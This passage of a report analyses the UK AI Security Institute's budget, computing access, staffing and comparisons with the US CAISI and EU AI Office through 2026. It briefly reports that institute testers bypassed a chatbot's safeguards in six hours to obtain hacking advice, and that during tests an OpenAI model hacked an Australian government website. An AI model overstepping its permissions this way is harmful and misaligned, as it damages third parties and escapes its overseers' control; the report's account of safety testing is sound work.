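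The figure probably dates from November 2023. Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement* reported that the Treasury then put total planned investment in computing at "more than £1.5 billion". The plans at the time came to £1.6 billion: £800 million for Edinburgh, £300 million for the first phase of the AIRR and £500 million for its expansion. They also match the two programmes that the institute names. If the figure does date from then, the government shelved about four-fifths of the sum in August 2024.

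The institute may instead have based the claim on the 2025 plans, which total about £1.75 billion for the AIRR and Edinburgh. The number would then be current again. Either way, most of the money was for machines that were not yet running in late 2026. Isambard-AI, the most powerful machine available to the institute, cost £225 million.

### How much does the institute actually use?

DSIT promised the institute dedicated capacity without specifying the number of GPU-hours, and the institute's website doesn't give one either. If the institute had 10% of Isambard-AI, for example, it could use about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, more than three times the maximum for a UKRI project. If the machine lasts five years, a tenth of its £225 million cost comes to £4.5 million a year, excluding electricity and staff. That would be a useful addition to a budget of £60 million, but far less than £1.5 billion.

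It is also unclear how much the institute has used Isambard-AI. The short descriptions of its work on its blog, which run from February 2024 to October 2026, do not mention the machine, but this is weak evidence because they rarely mention computers. The institute's papers are a better place to look, because researchers usually credit a supercomputer in their acknowledgements.

Security may limit what the institute does on a university machine with many outside users. Such a machine is an awkward place to study how models could help with weapons or cyber attacks, unless the institute's part is well separated from the rest. DSIT accepted in its roadmap that the institute needs reliable computing in "trusted environments".

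There are clearer signs that the institute uses the cloud. In July 2026 its engineers published *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a case study in which they used AI models to look for security mistakes in the institute's research platform. The title suggests that at least part of the platform runs in the cloud. The institute's tests of companies' models also need servers it can set up and wipe quickly, which cloud providers offer.

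The cost of this computing power is unknown. None of the nine DSIT contracts in the earlier table of suppliers is with a cloud company. DSIT may have bought cloud services for several teams under one contract, which would make the institute's share hard to separate. The Amazon cloud credits described in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) are for the Alignment Project's grant holders, not for the institute's own tests. The institute announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, but described it as joint work on testing and research rather than a supply of computing power.

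## Is it the largest and best-funded government team of its kind?

The AI Security Institute is very probably the best-funded government body whose main job is testing advanced AI. Its £60 million budget for 2026-27 is about eight times that of its US counterpart. It is less clearly the largest, because published comparisons cover few countries and the EU's AI Office, which is mainly a regulator, may employ more people.

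### Who makes the claim

The British government has made the funding claim most firmly. In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the UK was "investing more than any other nation", and in September 2026 the Cabinet Office called the AI Security Institute the best-funded body of its kind. In June 2026 the institute listed its funding and technical staff on its own website but did not rank itself against other bodies.

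The New York Times called the institute "one of the world's largest and best-funded government efforts" on AI's potentially catastrophic risks, which allows that another may be larger. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Security Institute (AISI)*, an entry in an online directory, calls it the largest government team in the world dedicated to understanding what AI can do and its risks, but gives no figures.

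The answer depends on what "of its kind" means. The fairest comparison is with other bodies that mainly test advanced AI models for a government and study their risks. That excludes regulators, whose staff enforce rules, and research funders, which pass most of their money to others. It also excludes intelligence and defence agencies, which may test AI on budgets that outsiders can't see.

The table includes the EU's AI Office, which falls outside this definition, because it is the strongest rival in staff numbers. Dollar sums use the rate CNA gave in October 2026, $1 to £0.7472. The Canadian sum uses an assumed rate of C$1 to £0.54. A dash marks a missing figure, not a zero.

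| Body | Yearly budget | In pounds | Staff | Period of figures | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m | £60m | Over 100 technical staff | 2026-27 | Testing advanced AI and researching its risks |
| US centre (CAISI) | $10m | £7.5m | Less than a third of the UK institute's | US financial year 2026; staff, July 2026 | Testing AI, standards and support for US industry |
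| EU AI Office | – | – | More than 140 planned | May 2024 | Enforcing EU rules on AI |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10m on average | £5.4m | – | Announced November 2024 | Research on AI safety |

The Canadian government launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. The New York Times also lists similar institutes in Australia, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, but doesn't give their budgets or staff numbers. The UK institute probably receives more than most of them, given how far it is ahead of the US and Canadian ones, but those two comparisons don't prove that it is ahead of them all. China is the least certain case, because a large state research system could do similar work without one dedicated budget.

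### Is the US budget really one-eighth of the UK's?

The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, "about one-eighth" of its UK counterpart's budget. The article doesn't give the UK figure, but the ratio matches the institute's official budget of £60 million for 2026-27, which is 8.0 times the US centre's £7.5 million at the October exchange rate. With the previous year's budget of £69 million, the ratio would have been about nine to one.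 The article's ratio does not seem to include any of the extra £120 million from the October Budget.

The $10 million figure is slightly uncertain. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress as providing "up to" that amount, while House members treated it as a firm allocation in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre's existing funding as $11 million and does not explain the difference.

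CAISI has also received money from outside its normal budget. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. That included $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for improving government technology. Transformer's claim that the UK institute had "almost six times the funding" fits this higher US figure and the £66 million on the UK institute's website.

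The loan may date from 2024, when GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* announced $10 million for the centre from the same fund. If this is the same money, CAISI may have spent part of it before 2026, and $15 million would be too high for that year. A member of Congress quoted in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute* called the 2024 award a "one-time grant". Congress had turned down her request for another $10 million in the regular budget.

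The next table compares several US figures with the UK institute's £60 million and with the £90 million a year it would average if the government spends the extra £120 million by March 2030.

| US figure | In pounds | UK at £60m | UK at £90m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m: approved for CAISI in 2026 | £7.5m | 8.0 times | 12.0 times |
| $11m: NIST's figure for existing funding | £8.2m | 7.3 times | 11.0 times |
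| $15m: including half of the loan | £11.2m | 5.4 times | 8.0 times |
| $27m: requested for 2027 | £20.2m | 3.0 times | 4.5 times |
| $56m: all of NIST's AI work in 2026 | £41.8m | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |

The UK institute is ahead on every line. Its lead over NIST's entire AI programme is small, but that programme also covers guidelines and standards, for which the UK institute has no equivalent budget. Other US departments may also pay for AI testing. The Department of Energy, for instance, has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. The eight-to-one ratio therefore compares two organisations, not their governments' total spending on AI safety.

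The New York Times might also give readers a very different impression, because it reported £360 million of government backing for the UK institute alongside about $10 million for CAISI "this year". The ratio between those figures is 48 to one, but the £360 million covers several unspecified years. The £240 million settlement and the extra £120 million also add up to £360 million, but this is a coincidence, as the article came out five months before the October Budget.

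### How many people work at the US centre?

The UK institute is clearly larger than CAISI. Transformer reported that it had more than three times CAISI's staff, without giving either number. If Transformer counted only the UK's 100 technical staff, CAISI had at most about 33 people. If it counted all UK employees, and there were 150 to 200 of them, CAISI had at most about 50 to 66. NIST does not give a separate staff count for CAISI in its budget submission, but all of NIST's AI work together had 93 permanent positions in 2026.

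CAISI also has a wider job. The priorities NIST (2026) listed for it in March include spreading the use of AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. So only part of its small budget pays for the kind of testing the UK institute does.

The two institutes also differ in pay. For its new CAISI posts, NIST budgeted salaries of $143,913 (about £108,000) for most specialists and $169,279 (about £126,000) for the most senior. The UK institute can pay up to £145,000. On these figures, it can outbid the American institute for a researcher who wants to work in government, even though technology jobs often pay less in Britain.

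### Could the United States catch up?

The Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, in the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of new models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST planned 34 new positions, which could double CAISI's staff if it has about 33. At the same time, the administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget by more than half, although much of that cut came from one-off projects that were ending anyway.

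*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the CAISI request as $28 million. The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, including just under $1 million for inflation, and the presentation seems to have added all of the inflation money to CAISI.

Some members of Congress wanted to give CAISI more money. A bill to give it a firm basis in law includes $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million, or about £75 million. That is more than the UK institute's £60 million but less than £90 million. Obernolte proposed the larger sum as an amendment and then withdrew it. If the bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

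None of this had clearly reached CAISI by November 2026. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the financial year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The article is about military construction, which a temporary law funds until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level. Such laws usually cover most of the government, so CAISI was probably still on the roughly $10 million that The Associated Press reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, proposed $1.1 billion for NIST but gave no figure for CAISI.

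CAISI has problems besides money. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. NIST had told Congress that the requested budget increase would double the number of published reports in 2027, from four to eight, but the centre could not publish them if the ban remained.

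### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. When the Commission set out the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. That is more than the UK institute's "over 100", but the Commission's figure includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, while the UK figure excludes such staff. Only one of the office's five original units was specifically for AI safety.

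The UK institute may have 150 to 200 employees in total, which would be about as many as the Commission planned to have, or more. However, the UK total is an estimate and the Commission's plan is more than two years old, so neither is good evidence of which team was larger in late 2026.

The UK claim to be largest is therefore strongest for technical staff who test advanced AI. If every government body that oversees AI companies is counted, the AI Office may well be larger. Size also matters less in that comparison, because the law lets the Commission demand documents from AI companies and evaluate their models, while the UK institute has to ask for access.

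### How does it compare with the companies it tests?

The institute has far less money than the AI developers. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA. That is about £9 billion, or 130 times the institute's £69 million budget for 2025-26. A budget of £100 million would still be about a ninetieth of Anthropic's spending.

This gap rules out research that requires training a model of similar size. But it is a poor measure of whether the institute can test models well, because testing a model costs far less than building it and running it for millions of users.

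The institute's results suggest that a small team can find serious problems. The New York Times reported that its researchers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They needed about six hours to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking advice. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it.

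The institute has a larger budget than CAISI, and this seems to make a difference too. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This evidence is only suggestive, since companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported problems privately.

It is also easier to show that a safeguard can fail than to show that it is safe, because one successful attack proves a weakness exists, while a safeguard that survives many attacks may still have one that testers missed. Testers with more people and time can search more widely, so the institute's size matters most when it finds no weaknesses and ministers want to know how much that result should reassure them.

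More money would not solve the institute's problems with access, which depends on the companies. Its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their safety measures but keep their training methods secret.

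Independent testing firms face a similar problem with less protection. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the use of such firms, but The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the testers' access and drop their evaluations. A developer can also refuse to cooperate with the UK institute but cannot end its funding, a difference that a comparison of staff numbers would not show.

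## Has the budget held up when government spending was squeezed?

In 2026-27, the government cut the institute's research budget to £60 million a year. The 2025-26 budget was initially £66 million and ended at £69 million. The cut is larger after inflation, and it came while DSIT's total research budget was growing. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 more than reverses the cut.

The table compares the budget with and without that money. It assumes the institute receives all of the £120 million by March 2030, which the Treasury has not confirmed. Figures in brackets use £69 million as the starting point instead of £66 million.

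| Test | Without the extra £120m | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly budget from 2026-27 to 2029-30, in cash | Down 9% (13%) | Up 36% (30%) |
| The same, after inflation | Down 14% (18%) | Up 29% (23%) |
| Share of DSIT's research budget (0.47% in 2025-26) | 0.41% | 0.62% |
| 2023 pledge to repeat the 2024-25 budget every year to 2029-30 | Met in total if that budget was £61.8m or less | Met in total if it was £85.8m or less |

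### In cash and after inflation

How the Treasury spreads the £120 million makes little difference to whether the budget recovers in cash terms. Raising the annual budget from £60 million back to £69 million takes £9 million a year, so the new money could fill that gap for 13 years. The start date matters more in the short run, because if the first payment comes in April 2027, the institute will have spent a full year on the lower budget.

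The usual way to adjust government budgets for inflation is with the GDP deflator, which the UK government's *GDP deflators at market prices, and money GDP* (2014) describes as a measure of general inflation in the domestic economy. It covers the prices of everything the country produces, not only what households buy. Quarterly figures from the Office for National Statistics imply that these prices rose by about 2.4% between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. On that basis, the £60 million for 2026-27 is worth about £58.6 million in 2025-26 prices.

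For later years, the table uses inflation of 2% a year. At that rate, the same £60 million would be worth £55.2 million by 2029-30, 16% less than the original £66 million. At 3%, it would be worth £53.6 million. The higher rate is possible, at least at first. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), a forecast by the independent budget watchdog, puts consumer price inflation at 3.5% in 2027 before it returns to 2% in 2028.

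The OBR also calculates that higher inflation since the 2025 spending review has cut the real value of ministries' spending limits by £7 billion a year, roughly 1% of what they spend. A 1% loss on £60 million is £600,000, about the cost of three researchers at the institute's top salary. The unexpected inflation has therefore cost the institute much less than the settlement, which took away £6 million to £9 million a year.

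General inflation is only a rough guide to the institute's costs. Salaries for AI researchers may rise faster than other prices, and testing more capable models can require longer, more expensive runs.

### Compared with other science bodies

DSIT's research budget was £13.9 billion in 2025-26 and £58.5 billion for the following four years, an average of about £14.6 billion a year. The institute would have needed £278 million over those four years to keep its original share. It got £240 million, £38 million less. The extra £120 million brings its total to £360 million, £82 million more than that share required. The comparison has been partly hypothetical since July 2026, when the government put science and the institute under different ministries.

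DSIT's October 2025 plans list budgets for nine organisations and programmes. The institute is the only organisation whose budget was due to be lower in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. Britain's contribution to EU research programmes was also due to fall, partly because a temporary scheme for researchers was winding down.

The next table compares the institute with three other bodies. ARIA funds high-risk research, the National Measurement System maintains the country's measurement standards, and the National Academies include the Royal Society. The inflation adjustment is the same as before.

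| Body | 2025-26 | 2029-30 | Change in cash | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | £184m | £400m | +117% | +100% |
| National Measurement System | £130m | £145m | +12% | +3% |
| National Academies | £217m | £235m | +8% | 0% |
| AI Security Institute, as planned in October 2025 | £66m | £60m | −9% | −16% |
| AI Security Institute, with the £120m spread over three years from 2027-28 | £66m | £100m | +52% | +39% |

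ARIA is an unusual case because it was still building up its programmes, and DSIT said it would look for chances to increase its funding further. The other two are better comparisons because they are established bodies without big expansion plans. DSIT roughly protected both of their budgets from inflation, but it did not protect the institute's, although it said that money was meant to maintain current operations.

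UKRI, the largest body on the list, is not a useful comparison because, as CaSE pointed out, its figures from 2026-27 onwards include programmes that the 2025-26 figure leaves out. The last row of the table slightly favours the institute, because it includes money from the 2026 Budget while the other bodies' figures date from a year earlier.

### Did the government keep its 2023 pledge?

In November 2023 the government promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024-25 funding every year until the end of the decade. The 2024-25 amount is still unknown, so funding in later years can only show the most it could have been if the government kept its promise.

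The institute was due to receive £309 million over the five years from 2025-26 to 2029-30 (£69 million plus £240 million), an average of £61.8 million a year. If the 2024-25 budget was £70 million, for example, the pledge was worth £350 million and the planned funding was £41 million short of it. The extra £120 million brings the total to £429 million, which would exceed the pledge by £79 million.

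The government promised "an annual amount", so the pledge can also be read more strictly, as applying to each year separately. On this reading, the government misses the pledge in 2026-27 if the 2024-25 budget was more than £60 million, unless some of the extra money arrives before April 2027.

The pledge also depended on the institute showing that it still needed the funding. There is no sign that ministers ever argued that a smaller budget was consistent with the pledge because the need had fallen. That argument would be hard to reconcile with their decision to add £120 million a year after confirming the lower budget.

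### What each round of savings meant for the institute

In July 2024 the new Labour government announced a large shortfall in the public finances, and the savings that followed included the shelved computing projects. Reeves (2025), in *Spending Review 2025 speech*, still cited a "£22bn black hole" almost a year after the announcement. There is no known announcement of a cut to the institute's own budget, but without a figure for 2024-25, an unannounced reduction during the year can't be ruled out.

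The October 2024 Budget raised government spending by £70 billion a year, according to the OBR's *Budget delivers large increases in spending, tax and borrowing*. Then in March 2025 a worse forecast led the government to cut ministries' planned day-to-day spending for 2026 to 2029, as the trade union Prospect noted. In April 2025 DSIT described "an extremely difficult fiscal position" but still listed £66 million for the institute among its continuing investments.

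The institute lost money in the June 2025 spending review. Ministries agreed to find almost £14 billion a year in savings by 2028-29, and City AM reported that these would include cuts to the civil service's administration costs. Those targets probably had little to do with the institute's lower settlement. The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* measures savings against day-to-day budgets, but the institute's £60 million is in the research budget, most of which counts as capital.

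Cuts to administration could still affect the institute indirectly, through the services and any staff that its ministry pays for from the day-to-day budget. Lower administration budgets also put pressure on civil service jobs, and the institute has no published exemption. But its technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and about the end of 2025, so any job cuts at the institute did not reduce its overall number of researchers and engineers.

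In November 2025 the government asked for another £4.9 billion in efficiency savings. Civil Service World (2025) reported that these would equal 0.5% of budgets in 2028-29 and apply to every ministry, though the NHS and the Ministry of Defence could keep what they saved. The institute had no such concession, but it would lose only £300,000 even if its share came out of the £60 million.

The October 2026 Budget came at a bad time for the public finances. War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and interest rates had risen. The government's main target was to cover day-to-day spending from its revenues by 2029-30. It was on course to do so with £15 billion to spare, £7 billion less than a year earlier, and the Office for Budget Responsibility gave it only a 56% chance of success.

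The Budget cut ministries' capital budgets by 1%, which LBC reported was meant to help fill a £4.7 billion gap in defence funding. No report mentions an exemption for the institute. If its parent ministry passed the cut on in full, the institute would lose about £1.8 million over the three years to 2029-30, which is small compared with the £120 million it gained in the same Budget.

The next spending review, in 2027, is a bigger risk. Hindustan Times' *Britain’s defensive budget did little to tackle deeper problems* says most ministries' budgets would shrink by 2.6% a year after inflation over the final three years of the OBR's forecast under current plans. The institute's original settlement was nearly that tight, because a budget fixed at £60 million loses about 2% of its value each year when inflation is 2%.

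### Why was it cut in 2025 and given more in 2026?

The government cut the institute's budget by £9 million in 2026-27, but not for lack of money for AI. In the same year, the budget of DSIT's Digital Economy Unit rose by £150.3 million, which DSIT attributed mainly to the expansion of the AI Research Resource and to Sovereign AI, including its investments in start-ups. Ministers therefore seem to have preferred to spend on computing and companies, though DSIT never said it was choosing between these and the institute.

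The Conservatives created the institute, Labour kept it under Keir Starmer, and Burnham moved it to the centre of government. This support probably explains why nobody closed the institute, but not why its budget changed, because Labour both cut and increased its funding.

The institute's small size may also have helped protect its budget, though this is an inference. Closing it would save £60 million a year, about 1% of the gap in defence funding. Extra money is also easy to afford. If most of the £120 million counts as investment, it will hardly affect the government's main target, which covers only day-to-day spending. But a small budget is easy to cut without much protest, and nobody seems to have objected publicly when the institute's was cut in 2025.

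The link to national security has stronger evidence, at least for 2026. HM Treasury listed the £120 million under "AI Security" and argued that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if it could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. According to Professional Security, the Budget warned that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. But the security label alone did not protect the budget in 2025, when the lower settlement came four months after the government put "Security" in the institute's name in February.

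There is less evidence that ministers paid for the institute because of its value to foreign policy. The Treasury did not mention diplomacy among its reasons for the £120 million, though its wish to stay "at the forefront" of understanding AI's risks could be read that way. The institute does give Britain something to offer its allies. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was testing the latest models after work with AI developers and the US government, according to the news agency WAM.

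The extra money most likely came when it did because of the AI incidents of 2026. An AFP report in The Straits Times mentioned the money alongside security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including one in which an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The Treasury's announcement does not name these incidents, but ministers were thinking about them. Twelve days earlier, the AI minister had warned that failures of increasingly autonomous systems could become far more serious, and the Budget included £40 million for a unit to deal with rogue AI agents.

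One event in the AFP report came too late to have influenced the decision. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The Treasury had sent the OBR its final policy decisions on 20 October, almost certainly including the £120 million, so the earlier incidents are more likely to have influenced it.

The change of government is another possible reason. Healey replaced Reeves in July 2026, and he may have valued the institute more than she did. The incidents and the change of ministers happened within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

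### Should the institute get more money, or less?

The trade association techUK asked for more funding for the institute before the 2026 Budget. It calls the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI and says it gives the country technical expertise and influence. These are reasons to have a good institute, and they would apply at £60 million as well as at £90 million. In its published summary, techUK doesn't say how much more money the institute needed or how the institute should spend it.

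Other companies also welcomed the money, but some had different priorities. James Mackay, chief executive of MetaCompliance, which sells security training, told Professional Security that the £120 million would help show what safe use of AI looks like. He added that many cyber attacks still begin with human error and that employers need to train their staff. In ITPro, Mark Boost of Civo was more concerned with getting public spending to British companies. Both would gain commercially if governments and employers followed their advice.

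techUK itself pointed to a gap elsewhere. The government has a plan to develop independent companies that check AI systems, but techUK says the plan has no dedicated funding. Some of the £120 million could have gone there. Such companies could check far more systems than one government institute, though they would depend on the developers for business and access. techUK is a partner in that plan, so it has an interest in this as well.

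Nobody appears to have published an argument that the AI Security Institute's budget is too large. The nearest is a general case against new commitments by Boboc (2026), chief economist of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. *Five lessons from the OBR forecasts* argues that the public finances are hard to repair if the government keeps adding to its spending, but does not mention the AI Security Institute. It also notes that forecast borrowing over three years has risen by £46.7 billion since March; £120 million is about 0.3% of that increase.

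A more specific objection is that the institute may struggle to spend an extra £40 million a year well. That would pay for about 190 more researchers at its top salary, or 280 at an average of £100,000. Even the smaller number would take at least four years to hire at the institute's past rate of three or four new technical staff a month. Until then, much of the money would have to go on other things, such as computing, outside contractors or research grants.

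That need not be wasteful. Longer tests can reveal abilities that shorter ones miss, and the planned second round of the institute's largest grant programme did not open in the summer of 2026. But neither the institute nor the Treasury has published a plan showing what the extra £120 million would buy, so it is hard to judge whether that amount is justified.
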